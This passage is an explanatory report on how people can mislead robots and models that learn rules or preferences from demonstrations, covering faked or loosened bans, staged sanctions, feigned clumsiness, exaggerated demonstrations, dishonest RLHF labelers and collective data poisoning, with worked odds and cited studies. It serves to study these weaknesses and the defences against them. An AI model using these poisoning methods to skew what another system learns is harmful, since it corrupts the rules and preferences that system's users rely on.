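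Suppose the robot is strict, meaning it assumes nobody ever breaks a ban. It expects everyone to walk around if there is a ban and one person in five to do so if there isn't, so each avoidance multiplies the odds of a ban by 5. Three avoidances bring the robot's confidence in a ban to about 56 percent, and five bring it to about 97 percent. If somebody then cuts through, the probability falls to zero, because the robot assumes this could not happen under a ban, and later avoidances cannot raise it again.

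A more tolerant robot assumes a violation rate of 5 percent. Each avoidance multiplies the odds of a ban by 4.75, because 95 percent of people would walk around under a ban and 20 percent would without one. Each crossing divides the odds by 16. Five avoidances still bring the robot's confidence to 96 percent, so tolerance barely slows its learning. After 100 avoidances, one crossing is enough to make the strict robot give up the ban, but it takes 55 to bring the tolerant robot below even odds.

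Scobee and Sastry hoped in 2019 to relax the assumption that experts always obey the constraints, but the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 still relies on it. Its training penalizes the network for marking as forbidden any place an expert visited, so a rule-breaker in the data would shrink the area the network learns to treat as forbidden.

### Giving up something tempting

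Now suppose the ward is crowded and the corridor is nearly as quick, so only 10 percent of people would cut through even if they were free to. Since 90 percent would walk around anyway, each avoidance multiplies the strict robot's odds by only 1.11. The strict robot needs about 44 avoidances to reach even odds, compared with three for the tempting shortcut, and the tolerant robot needs 85.

| Share who would use a permitted shortcut | Violation rate the robot expects | Effect of an avoidance on the odds | Effect of a crossing on the odds | Avoidances to reach even odds | Crossings to get below even odds after 100 avoidances |
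|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | × 5 | falls to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 5% | × 4.75 | ÷ 16 | 3 | 55 |
| 10% | 0% | × 1.11 | falls to 0 | 44 | 1 |
| 10% | 5% | × 1.06 | ÷ 2 | 85 | 2 |

As with the two bridges, an avoidance tells the robot more when the walker seems to have given up more. Under Scobee and Sastry's exponential formula with β at 1, if the shortcut is worth r points more than the corridor, an avoidance multiplies the strict robot's odds by

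1 + exp(r)

Someone who wants to fake a ban on a shortcut can do so in fewer walks if the shortcut is more tempting, but they don't give up fewer points overall. A shortcut that 80 percent of people would take is worth about 1.4 points more than the corridor, so someone who avoids it on three walks gives up 4.2 points. Someone who avoids a shortcut that 99 percent would take gives up 4.6 points on a single walk, but that one walk is enough to reach even odds that the shortcut is banned.

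Avoiding the 10 percent shortcut costs the typical person nothing, because she prefers the corridor anyway, and it teaches the robot very little.

### Why loosening is usually easier

A person who crosses the ward to loosen a ban gets the shortcut she wanted and mainly risks a scolding, while a person who wants to tighten the ban has to walk the long way around. With a strict robot, one crossing outweighs any number of detours.

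Tolerance narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Over many passages, the robot's inference depends on the share that are crossings. With the tempting shortcut, crossings and avoidances cancel out for the tolerant robot when about 36 percent of passages are crossings. If there is a ban, ordinary people cross 5 percent of the time, so somebody who always crosses must account for about 33 percent of all passages to tip the robot toward "no ban". If there is no ban, ordinary people cross 80 percent of the time, so somebody who always walks around must account for about 55 percent of passages to tip the robot toward inferring one.

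With the 10 percent shortcut, the balance point is 7 percent, and the corresponding shares are only 2.4 percent for loosening and 28 percent for tightening. Ordinary behavior in this case looks much the same with or without a ban, so a few persistent people can outweigh everybody else. It takes them a long time because each passage provides so little information. Even without interference, the tolerant robot would need about 275 passages to give even odds to a ban that really exists.

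These figures count passages rather than people. A robot that treats every passage as independent gives one porter who walks past forty times the same weight as forty different porters, unless its designers limit how much evidence one person can supply.

A learner's initial belief can also make a norm easier to loosen than to tighten, or the reverse. Tan and Ong found that many of their participants were already certain of the norm before they saw anybody act, so compliance could raise their belief very little, while a violation could lower it a lot. By contrast, if a robot starts out giving a ban a 1 percent probability, there is nothing to loosen until other people's behavior has persuaded it that the ban exists.

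Loosening can also reinforce itself when learners watch each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents that died after a fixed time and were replaced by newcomers who knew none of the norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations faded, and they did not reliably last even when agents lived for 600 steps.

One likely reason is that the agents chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. Observers then saw less evidence that the obligation existed and became less likely to carry it out themselves. None of these agents was trying to mislead anyone, but a strategic demonstrator in such a group might only need to start the decline, which could then continue without further effort.

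### False exceptions and false scope

Someone who cannot get rid of a ban may still be able to lead the robot to infer an exception to it. Suppose the robot also considers the possibility that the ward is closed by day but open at night, and gives this a tenth of the prior probability of a ban at all hours. It has seen 100 avoidances, 90 by day and 10 at night. The daytime avoidances fit both bans equally well, so only the night record can distinguish them. Seven night crossings are enough to make the daytime-only ban more probable, while discrediting the ban altogether takes 55 crossings.

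Exceptions are easy to create because the demonstrator has to outweigh only the evidence from one context, and she can choose a context in which few other people are around. A robot that never considered the time of day would be immune to this trick, because it would treat the seven crossings as ordinary violations, about as many as it expects at a violation rate of 5 percent. But it also couldn't learn a real rule about visiting hours. A strategic demonstrator can invent more kinds of exception when the learner can represent more of them.

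A false scope is a mistake about whom a norm covers. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) shows how easily a choice of examples can change what people believe about a norm's scope. The researchers told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants. In most versions, two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, shared the island, and the same proportion of each wore ribbons. The researchers then pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same people, and said each was breaking a rule. Participants had to work out whether the rule applied to everybody or only to that people.

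The task relies on the *size principle*, which says that among rules that fit the examples, a narrower rule makes those examples more probable. Suppose all four observed violations come from one group that makes up 20 percent of the population. If the rule covers everyone, each violation has a one in five chance of coming from that group, so the four examples are 625 times as probable under a rule for that group alone. If the group makes up 80 percent, they are only 2.4 times as probable under the narrow rule.

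Participants followed this logic, but much less sharply. They confined the rule to the group in 54 percent of usable responses when it was a 20 percent minority, in 43 percent when it was an 80 percent majority, and in 19 percent when it was the only group on the island. In a second study with 120 children, those aged seven and eight also considered the proportions, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. Both adults and children preferred broad rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicts.

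A robot that applied the size principle exactly would therefore be easier to influence than these participants were. Suppose the ban on cutting through the ward covers everyone, visitors make up 20 percent of the people who do it, and a porter wants porters to be exempt. He could scold visitors whenever they cross and say nothing to his colleagues. After four scoldings, the robot would have strong grounds to believe that the ban covers only visitors.

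The size principle is valid only if the examples are a fair sample of the violations, and he has deliberately skewed the sample. The island experiment cannot show how well he would do this in practice, because the researchers chose the examples and nobody had to hide a motive.

### Staged and withheld sanctions

The porter's method works because sanctions can outweigh a lot of ordinary behavior. In *NormGym*, for example, seeing others comply only narrows the list of possible norms, while a sanction shows directly what the community objects to. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that a sanction signals what is normative to the person sanctioned and to everyone who sees it or hears about it through gossip.

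The published model closest to the ward example comes from Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. Their learner watches agents move around a network of locations and compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. It treats routes and sanctions as separate pieces of evidence. In the experiments, it assumes that other agents notice 99 percent of violations and sanction 99 percent of those they notice. It also allows a 1 percent chance, at any step, of a punishment that has nothing to do with a norm, perhaps because the punisher is malicious. So

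P(sanction | violation) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

P(sanction | no violation) = 0.01

If someone does what a candidate norm forbids and is sanctioned, the odds that the norm exists rise about 98-fold. If no sanction follows, the odds fall by a factor of about 50.

With these figures, a crossing on the tempting route in the ward divides the tolerant robot's odds of a ban by 16. If an onlooker scolds the person who crosses, the crossing and the scolding together multiply the odds by about 6. A crossing that everyone watches in silence divides them by about 800. After 100 avoidances, 23 crossings in silence have the same effect as 55 crossings that the robot judges by movement alone.

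Staged scolding can also tighten the inferred constraints where few people are tempted to break them. On the route that only 10 percent of people would take, two people could act out a crossing and a telling-off. Each performance would multiply the odds of a ban by about 49, so two would raise the robot's confidence in a ban from 1 percent to 96 percent. If people only avoided the route, it would take 85 walks to reach even odds.

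Withholding sanctions is less dependable. It works against this learner because the learner expects a reaction to almost every violation, and busy hospital staff rarely react that often. If the learner instead expected scoldings for 30 percent of violations, a scolding would still multiply the odds by about 31, but silence would divide them by only 1.4.

Cranefield and colleagues allow for malicious punishment, but only as random noise. Their learner treats two undeserved punishments of the same act as a one in ten thousand coincidence, even though they may be planned. They suggest giving less weight to punishments from agents who often accuse trustworthy ones, but leave this for later work.

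Honest sanctions protect a learner against inferring norms that are too loose. In simulations on a network of 35 locations, the learner saw 20 journeys and any sanctions. When agents broke the norms 1 percent of the time, about 65 percent of the learner's plans obeyed the real norms. When agents broke them 60 percent of the time, 62 percent still did, although the learner missed more of the plans that the norms allowed. The violations were random, so a coordinated group that also left its violations unsanctioned would probably have done more damage.

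People take the punisher's character into account when they judge whether a punished act is wrong. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes it harshly, mildly or not at all. When the story said the authority cared about justice, participants judged punished acts considerably more wrong than unpunished ones, and harshly punished acts more wrong still. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, participants did not take punishment as a sign that the act was wrong.

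Punishment also had much less effect on participants who already had firm beliefs about the act. When they were sure it was harmless, they tended to conclude that the authority was biased. A learner like the one Cranefield and colleagues built doesn't consider whether the punisher is biased, so a staged sanction that would make a human observer suspicious could still lead it to infer a norm.

A staged sanction need not hurt anyone either. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided it communicates disapproval. Two friends could therefore stage a convincing scolding with almost no effort or harm. According to Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, people who punish already consider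 what observers will conclude about their values and motives. They would probably find it easy to consider what a watching robot will conclude too.

### Feigned inability

People also avoid things because they can't do them safely, and a learner may mistake this for a rule. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that constraint learning inherently makes this mistake. Their example is a driver who crosses a forest without hitting any trees. The *failure set* contains the situations in which the car has already hit a tree. A car traveling fast and two meters from a trunk may not have hit anything yet, but if it can no longer stop or turn in time, it will crash. The learned constraint is the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every situation of this kind as well as the failures themselves. Its size depends on how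 well the car brakes and steers.

The proof first shows that every driver who enters the tube later crashes, and no other driver does. "Don't hit trees" and "stay out of the tube" therefore lead to the same best driving, so no collection of safe journeys can show which rule the driver was following.

The second step concerns what a learner does with such journeys. An idealized constraint learner compares how often each situation occurs when nothing is forbidden with how often it occurs in the expert's driving:

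score(s) = log [frequency of s without constraints / frequency of s for the expert]

The score becomes infinite in situations the expert never visits, and the learner marks those situations as forbidden. If the expert visits every situation outside the tube at least occasionally, the forbidden region is exactly the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single task rarely covers so many situations, but point out that many different tasks together come closer.

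They tested the theory with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle, one with about twice the other's range of speed and steering. From roughly 200 demonstrations by each car, a standard algorithm learned a region that resembled the tube they had computed separately. The agile car's region closely matched the obstacle, while the clumsy car's was visibly larger. An agile robot given the clumsy car's constraint would avoid places where it could drive safely.

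Qadri and colleagues do not discuss demonstrators who pretend, but a capable person who acts clumsily produces the same data as a clumsy one. Suppose a porter pushes a trolley toward the ward door at 2 meters per second. If she can brake at 2 meters per second squared, she needs 1 meter to stop. If she always brakes at a quarter of that rate, she needs 4 meters, and a robot that learns from her will treat full speed within 4 meters of the door as forbidden. She has broken no rule and lost only a few seconds, so feigned clumsiness is an easy way to tighten a constraint, though it can only widen the margin around a boundary that the robot already has some reason to infer.

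Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the region that every constraint forbids. One honest porter with good brakes would then remove the false margin. But a single source could also remove a real prohibition, because the learner drops any region that is missing from even one constraint. The method therefore protects against feigned clumsiness but leaves the learner as vulnerable to loosening as the strict robot at the ward.

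A learner can also make the opposite mistake and take a rule for an inability. If the robot is certain that the porter's trolley is too wide for the ward, it learns nothing about a ban when she walks around, because she would have done so anyway. If it sees a 50 percent chance on each occasion that the trolley won't fit, the strict robot needs nine avoidances to reach even odds of a ban, instead of three. A porter who wants the robot to miss a real ban can therefore obey it in full view, as long as she seems to have no choice. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan recommend that learners distinguish an unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm. That would help a learner that sees a farmer struggle to pay a cleaner, but it would also give people a reason to fake the struggle.

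Some robots learn on the assumption that the demonstrator's limits are not worth copying. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied competent people working through a poor interface, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along only some of its axes at a time. These people's demonstrations are slow and jerky, and ordinary imitation reproduces the jerkiness. The researchers' method estimates from the demonstrations how close each situation is to the goal, ignoring which actions the person took. It then rewards the robot for progress and lets it look for faster routes. In a pick-and-place task on a real arm, this cut the time from 100 seconds to 12.

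The method assumes that the demonstrator has the right goal and does the best that the available actions allow. Its reward does not distinguish a movement that the joystick can't make from one that a rule forbids. If a porter walks around a ward because of a ban, a robot trained this way might attribute the detour to the limits of her equipment and cut straight through. A porter who wanted that result might therefore get it without breaking the ban herself.

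## When it pays to mislead the learner

Most ways of misleading a learner have some downside for the demonstrator. The walker who avoids a harmless gray cell takes a longer route, and the porter who brakes too early loses a few seconds. Whether they mislead it anyway depends on what they expect to gain from the system once it has learned.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, puts both sides of this trade-off into one sum. Several people demonstrate what they want, and a robot then acts to make their total reward as high as possible. Each person earns something while demonstrating and something more from what the robot does afterwards:

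utility = α × (reward from own demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (reward from the robot's actions)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. A strategic demonstrator in this model cares only about what the robot does, not what it believes.

### When demonstrations matter little

If α is close to zero, demonstrating is much like voting. Suppose three members of staff each show a delivery robot one of three routes. The robot takes the route shown most often and breaks ties at random. A nurse values the routes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One colleague shows the robot the 0.4 route, and the other shows it the 0.1 route. If the nurse shows her favorite, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she shows her second choice, that route wins and she gets 0.4, so she hides her favorite.

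A different way of counting would not solve the problem. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that when α is small enough, the only strategyproof procedures that don't use chance are those in which one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible. Gibbard later extended the result to procedures that use chance. For example, the robot could draw one demonstrator by lot and do what she wants. Nobody would gain by misleading it, but it would ignore everyone else.

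The theorem proves that somebody will have an incentive to mislead the learner in some situation, but not how common such situations are or how hard they are to exploit. Fickinger and colleagues looked for such a situation in a simulated grid of five by six cells, where three features determined the rewards. Two people each gave the robot one path of 40 steps. The robot pooled the paths and inferred a single reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the same exponential formula as Scobee and Sastry's method. It then followed the best path for that reward.

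The first person was always honest, and whether the second gained by misleading the learner depended on what the first valued. The second person cared about the first two features, with weights of 0.9 and 1, and not at all about the third. She did best by taking her favorite path when the first person valued only the first feature, but when the first person valued only the third, she did better by taking a path she would not otherwise have chosen.

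Her best strategy was to exaggerate. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the robot encounter each feature as often as the demonstrators did on average. If there are N demonstrators, each of them can pull that average to her own ideal by showing

N × (own ideal) − (total shown by the others)

Suppose a nurse wants the robot to spend 12 of its 40 steps near the beds, and a colleague shows it 4. If she honestly shows 12, the average is 8. If she shows 20, the average is 12, which is what she wants. With nine such colleagues, she would have to show 84 steps to bring the average to 12, but she has only 40. Unless others joined her, she could raise the average only to 7.6 by spending all 40 near the beds, compared with 4.8 if she were honest.

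A second version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, from December 2020, proves that for this family of learners a computer can find the best misleading path in polynomial time, so the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In the grid, the calculation took very little time. However, it uses the other person's demonstration and the robot's learning method, and a real demonstrator may know neither.

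### When honesty pays

Demonstrations often have consequences of their own, and these can make lying worse than honesty. If the nurse with three routes has to walk the route she shows, and cares about that walk as much as about the robot's choice, honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. Showing her second choice gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she no longer gains by lying. Of all the ways she could value the three routes, the share that would ever tempt her to lie falls from one third to one ninth.

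More demonstrations strengthen the effect. Fickinger and colleagues consider people who each choose among the same options T times, receive the reward for each choice, and then watch the robot choose once. They call a strategy truthful to the degree γ if the person picks a favorite option in that share of her demonstrations. Any strategy less truthful than γ is strictly worse than a fully truthful one if

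T > R* / ((1 − γ) × Δ)

Here R* is the reward of her best option and Δ is the gap between it and the next best.

If the best reward is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2, a person who gives more than 30 demonstrations always loses by being less than 90 percent truthful. With 31 demonstrations, for example, she would pick a worse option at least four times. She would give up 0.2 or more each time, so at least 0.8 in total, while the robot's single choice can return at most 0.6.

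If the robot counts only each person's most frequent choice, someone who gives seven demonstrations does best by being fully honest. She would have to lie at least four times to change her vote, and fewer lies would leave her worse off without changing it.

The weakness of this result is that the robot acts only once. If it acted 1,000 times, by the same arithmetic, the possible gain would rise to 600, and each person would have to give more than 30,000 demonstrations for the 90 percent guarantee to hold. A company that sells a trained robot wants it to act far more often than anyone demonstrated, which makes α small and the guarantee weakest.

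The December version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* turns the idea into advice for designers. It calls a procedure "collegial" if people get enough of their total reward from their own work rather than from the robot. It proves that every procedure becomes strategyproof once β, the weight people put on their demonstrations relative to the robot's actions, exceeds the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap in reward. In the example of a single choice with a best reward of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2, the threshold is 3. At that threshold, lying loses a person at least 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the most the robot could give back.

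In a gridworld test, the strategic person became honest when β rose above about 100, and the group's total reward increased considerably. This threshold for β isn't comparable with the threshold of 3, because the simulation balanced her reward against a measure of how far the pooled paths were from her ideal.

The paper's cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the tweets it received. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. The pranksters faced no consequences for their tweets, and the paper argues that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. This is plausible for profanity, which employers punish. But people at work can have other reasons to mislead a machine that learns from them.

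Honest demonstrations can also leave out information the robot needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for either of the others, but two honest people would never demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if she has not chosen it before. People then choose options in order from best to worst, which reveals their full rankings. With M options, the best achievable total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this method obtains, so the worst-case guarantee weakens as M grows.

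### Prohibitions that bind other people

All these results are about what people want. In this model, a demonstrator is truthful if she does what she likes best. A prohibition, however, is a fact about the community. A porter who cuts through a closed ward because she likes the shortcut is truthful about her preferences but gives the robot false evidence about the rule.

The natural penalty for lying therefore doesn't protect against loosening, because the porter gets the shortcut she wants, worth about 1.4 points in the earlier example. If colleagues scold her on 30 percent of crossings, each scolding has to take away more than about 4.7 points before she prefers the corridor. Making her demonstrations more consequential in other ways, which is part of the collegial approach, could even increase the temptation.

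Tightening has a downside, but it removes the limit on what she can gain. In the model of Fickinger and colleagues, a liar can gain at most her best reward, because the robot picks from the same options as she does. If the robot learns a ban that applies only to robots, she gains whatever the robots' absence is worth to her.

Suppose robots in the ward delay the porter by the equivalent of 0.1 points per walk, and she walks through it 20 times a day. Keeping them out saves her 2 points a day. Three detours are enough to bring the strict robot to even odds of a ban. They lose her 4.2 points, which she recovers within three days if the robots then stay out and have stopped learning from her. If the ban applied to her too, she would lose 1.4 points on each of her 20 walks, or 28 points a day, far more than the 2 she gains by keeping the robots out. A designer deciding how much to trust a demonstrator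 should therefore ask whether the rule she teaches will also apply to her.

Gibbard's exception for two outcomes applies if the robot only has to decide whether a route is closed or open. The robot could treat each person's conduct as a vote and follow the majority, and nobody would gain by voting against the outcome she prefers. But the robot would learn whether most people want a ban, not whether one exists. Even with a strategyproof procedure, it can learn a false norm when people care about the answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. Once the robot also considers whom the ban covers and what exemptions it has, there are more than two outcomes, and Gibbard's exception no longer covers the whole choice.

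### Hiding a preference

For some demonstrators, like the radar that Pattanayak and colleagues studied, the goal is only to keep the learner uncertain. Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains a closely related method that relies on a test from economics.

Suppose an observer records the prices a shopper faces and what she buys. If she buys basket A in a week when basket B would have cost less, she presumably likes A at least as much as B. If in another week she buys B although A would have cost less, the two purchases contradict each other. Under Afriat's theorem (1967), purchases fit some stable set of preferences exactly when they contain no such contradictions, either between two purchases or through a longer chain. The theorem also converts the purchases into a set of inequalities, whose solutions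 give the observer a range of preferences that would explain the purchases.

The shopper's true preferences satisfy these inequalities with some room to spare. The more room there is, the more confidently an observer can single them out. To hide them, Krishnamurthy's radar chooses slightly worse responses that bring its true preferences close to failing the test. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much it hides:

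remaining margin ≤ (1 − η) × original margin

At η = 0 the radar hides nothing, and at η = 1 its true preferences are on the edge of what the observer would accept. The radar searches for the responses that achieve the chosen η with the smallest loss of performance. This problem is hard to solve mathematically, so the radar may find only a locally best answer.

Krishnamurthy gives no figures for this loss but points to earlier simulations in which small sacrifices hid the radar's preferences well. Pattanayak and colleagues give a clearer idea of how much the radar must sacrifice, although their radar hides its spending limit, not its preferences, by slightly exceeding that limit. In their simulations of 100 rounds, with η set at values from 0.05 to 0.95, the radar had to overspend more as η rose. They describe the overspending as small compared with the damage to the observer's estimate.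 In both methods the radar knows which test the observer is running, which an ordinary person watched by a robot rarely would.

A person could use the same approach to loosen a norm without violating it. The robot at the ward treats a detour as evidence of a ban only because it believes the porter would have liked the shortcut. If she also takes slow routes elsewhere in the hospital, where no rule applies, the robot may conclude that she doesn't mind walking. If its estimate of how often she would use a permitted shortcut falls from 80 percent to 10 percent, the strict robot needs to see 44 detours instead of three to reach even odds of a ban. This would work only on a robot that estimates preferences from behavior, not on one that treats the reward as known.

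### What it costs to make feedback strategyproof

Many AI systems learn from people's judgments as well as from their behavior. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, people called labelers compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce what they seem to prefer. A labeler loses nothing directly by choosing the worse output, so this is close to the case where α is zero.

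*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a labeler can exploit this. Two labelers each care about only one feature of an answer, say brevity for the first and humor for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humor. A's total value to the two labelers is 1 and B's is 0.75, so if both labelers are honest, the system learns to give A.

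Now suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike humor as much as she likes brevity. The apparent total for A falls to 0.5, and B wins. Her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The damage can be much greater than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest labeler, among any number of honest ones, claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but that accompanies the answer she slightly prefers. One existing method then learns to give an answer that is nearly worthless to everybody, even though a very good one was available, and the liar gains almost nothing. More data would not help, because the example already assumes the system has learned everyone's reported preferences perfectly.

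Preventing such lies altogether can also greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. That is 20 percent with five labelers and 1 percent with 100.

The proof applies Gibbard's theorem and a closely related result by Mark Satterthwaite, which show that a strategyproof method without randomness must either obey one labeler or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it obeys a labeler whose favorite answer is everyone else's least favorite, and whose second choice is almost as good for her and is everyone else's favorite. The method picks her favorite, which has a total value of about 1, even though her second choice has a total value of about k. If the method instead chooses between two fixed options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. The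 proof extends to methods that use randomness.

These are worst cases, and labelers who mostly agree would lose far less. The result also doesn't rule out methods that do better on a narrower class of problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed data most probable). The method has three steps:

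- It estimates from each labeler's comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
- For each feature separately, it takes the median of the labelers' weights.
- It chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

Using the median instead of the average makes exaggeration useless. Suppose five labelers give a feature weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first labeler claims a weight of −100, the average falls to −19, and a system that used the average would avoid the feature. The median stays at 1. She can move it only by claiming a weight above 1, which pushes the system further from what she wants.

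This works only if the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The example with brevity and humor breaks that assumption, because the brief answer was the one without humor. When the assumption holds and the system has the exact reported weights, the method is fully strategyproof. When it has to estimate them, a labeler may gain a little by lying. The limit on her gain is proportional to √(d/n), apart from minor terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behavior that a lie could produce, not just the best behavior.

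If all labelers are honest, the shortfall from the best possible average reward is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term shrinks as labelers are added, because the median of a large group is usually close to its average. The second term grows, so each time the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

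The method may work better for separate prohibitions than for most preferences, since a robot can often obey any combination of prohibitions. But the method still learns a median of preferences, so if most staff want robots out of the ward, it will learn to keep them out, whether or not the hospital has such a rule.

### Meta's employees as demonstrators

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers to train AI. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. According to a memo that Reuters saw, the company's models were poor at simple tasks such as using dropdown menus, and staff could help just by doing their daily work. A Meta spokesperson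 said the models needed real examples of how people use computers.

The program was meant to teach skills, not norms, but recordings of people at work also show what they do and don't allow themselves to do. The employees knew they were training a machine, and some had reason to want it to learn badly. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work." Roytburg notes that Meta was preparing to cut up to 20 percent of its workforce at the time. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that some employees feared the data would help build their replacements.

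The employees protested openly. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap the program, and Business Standard's account mentions no attempt to feed the software misleading behavior. The collegial argument suggests that faking would have been unattractive because the demonstrations were the employees' actual jobs. Anyone who worked badly to mislead the software risked hurting her own job performance, and she supplied only a small part of the data.

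Bosworth had told staff that they could not opt out on their work laptops. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that after about two months of protest, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request a full exemption. Tolomia (2026) writes in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* that some workers would be able to opt out altogether.

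The pause addressed employees' legitimate worry that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, but it also let them select what a model could learn. The arguments for honesty depend on the learner seeing everything the demonstrator does, so that she can mislead it only by doing something she would rather not do. With a pause button, she can work as she likes and choose which parts the learner sees.

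Suppose employees break a rule about handling customer data on 20 of 100 occasions and pause the recording for 15 of those. The learner sees 80 cases of compliance and five violations, so it estimates a violation rate of about 6 percent instead of 20. The employees have faked nothing and may only have wanted to avoid trouble. If they instead paused the recording when they were carefully following the rule, the learner would see mostly violations and might conclude that there was no rule.

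People who pause recording for innocent reasons also distort the record. If everyone stops recording before opening an immigration document, the recordings contain no examples of how people handle one properly. A constraint learner like Scobee and Sastry's might even infer that opening such documents is forbidden, because it predicted that people would open them and the recordings never show anyone doing so.

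Within weeks, Meta halted the whole program for a different reason. Stan (2026) reported on June 23, in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, that sensitive data had been left exposed. According to Business Standard, a Meta engineer had discovered that the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. By mid-September Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings. It described the program as suspended and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The employees who object most to training AI agents could then opt out, and the models would learn from the colleagues who didn't mind.

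## How many people it takes to shift a trained model

Each Meta employee supplied only a small part of the recordings, as does almost anyone whose behavior trains a large model. One person who acts differently usually has little effect on what the model learns, but a group may have more. In *algorithmic collective action*, users jointly change their own data so that a platform's model learns something that suits them. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes research on such strategies for getting underrepresented musicians heard on streaming services and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

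Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how large the group has to be. In their model, a share s of all users agrees on a way to change its data, and the platform trains on the mixture:

training data = s × (the group's changed data) + (1 − s) × (everyone else's data)

A group *plants* a signal when it makes the model connect a feature of the data with an answer the group has chosen. For example, hospital staff might want the delivery robot to conclude that anyone wearing a blue lanyard may cut through the ward. A group *erases* a signal when it makes the model ignore a feature, such as the time of day. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, added *unplanting*, which stops the model from giving a particular answer when the signal is present but doesn't specify which answer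 should replace it. If the only possible answers are "permitted" and "forbidden", unplanting one means planting the other, so a group that loosens a ban unplants "forbidden" and plants "permitted".

### What a group can guarantee

Suppose the members can change both the features of their records and the labels, which are the answers attached to them. Hardt and colleagues prove that the group then succeeds in planting its signal at least this often:

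success ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/s × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε) × ξ

The first fraction is the number of other people's records per record from the group. ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ, between 0 and 1, is the largest lead any rival answer has over the group's answer in ordinary data with the signal. ε measures how far the trained model may fall short of the best possible reading of its data, and it is 0 for a perfect learner.

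Δ is 1 if a signal appears in one ordinary record in 1,000, always with the same rival answer. If the learner is also perfect (ε = 0), a group that supplies 1 percent of the data succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, because there are 99 other records for each of its own and the loss is 99 × 1 × 0.001, or about 0.1. The guarantee is 80 percent for a group with half a percent of the data, and almost zero for one with a tenth of a percent. If ε is 0.1, the middle term rises from 1 to 1.25, and the 1 percent group's guarantee falls to about 88 percent.

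The table gives the share of the data that guarantees 90 percent success against a perfect learner.

| How common the signal is in ordinary data | Rival answer always given (Δ = 1) | Rival answer slightly ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 record in 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
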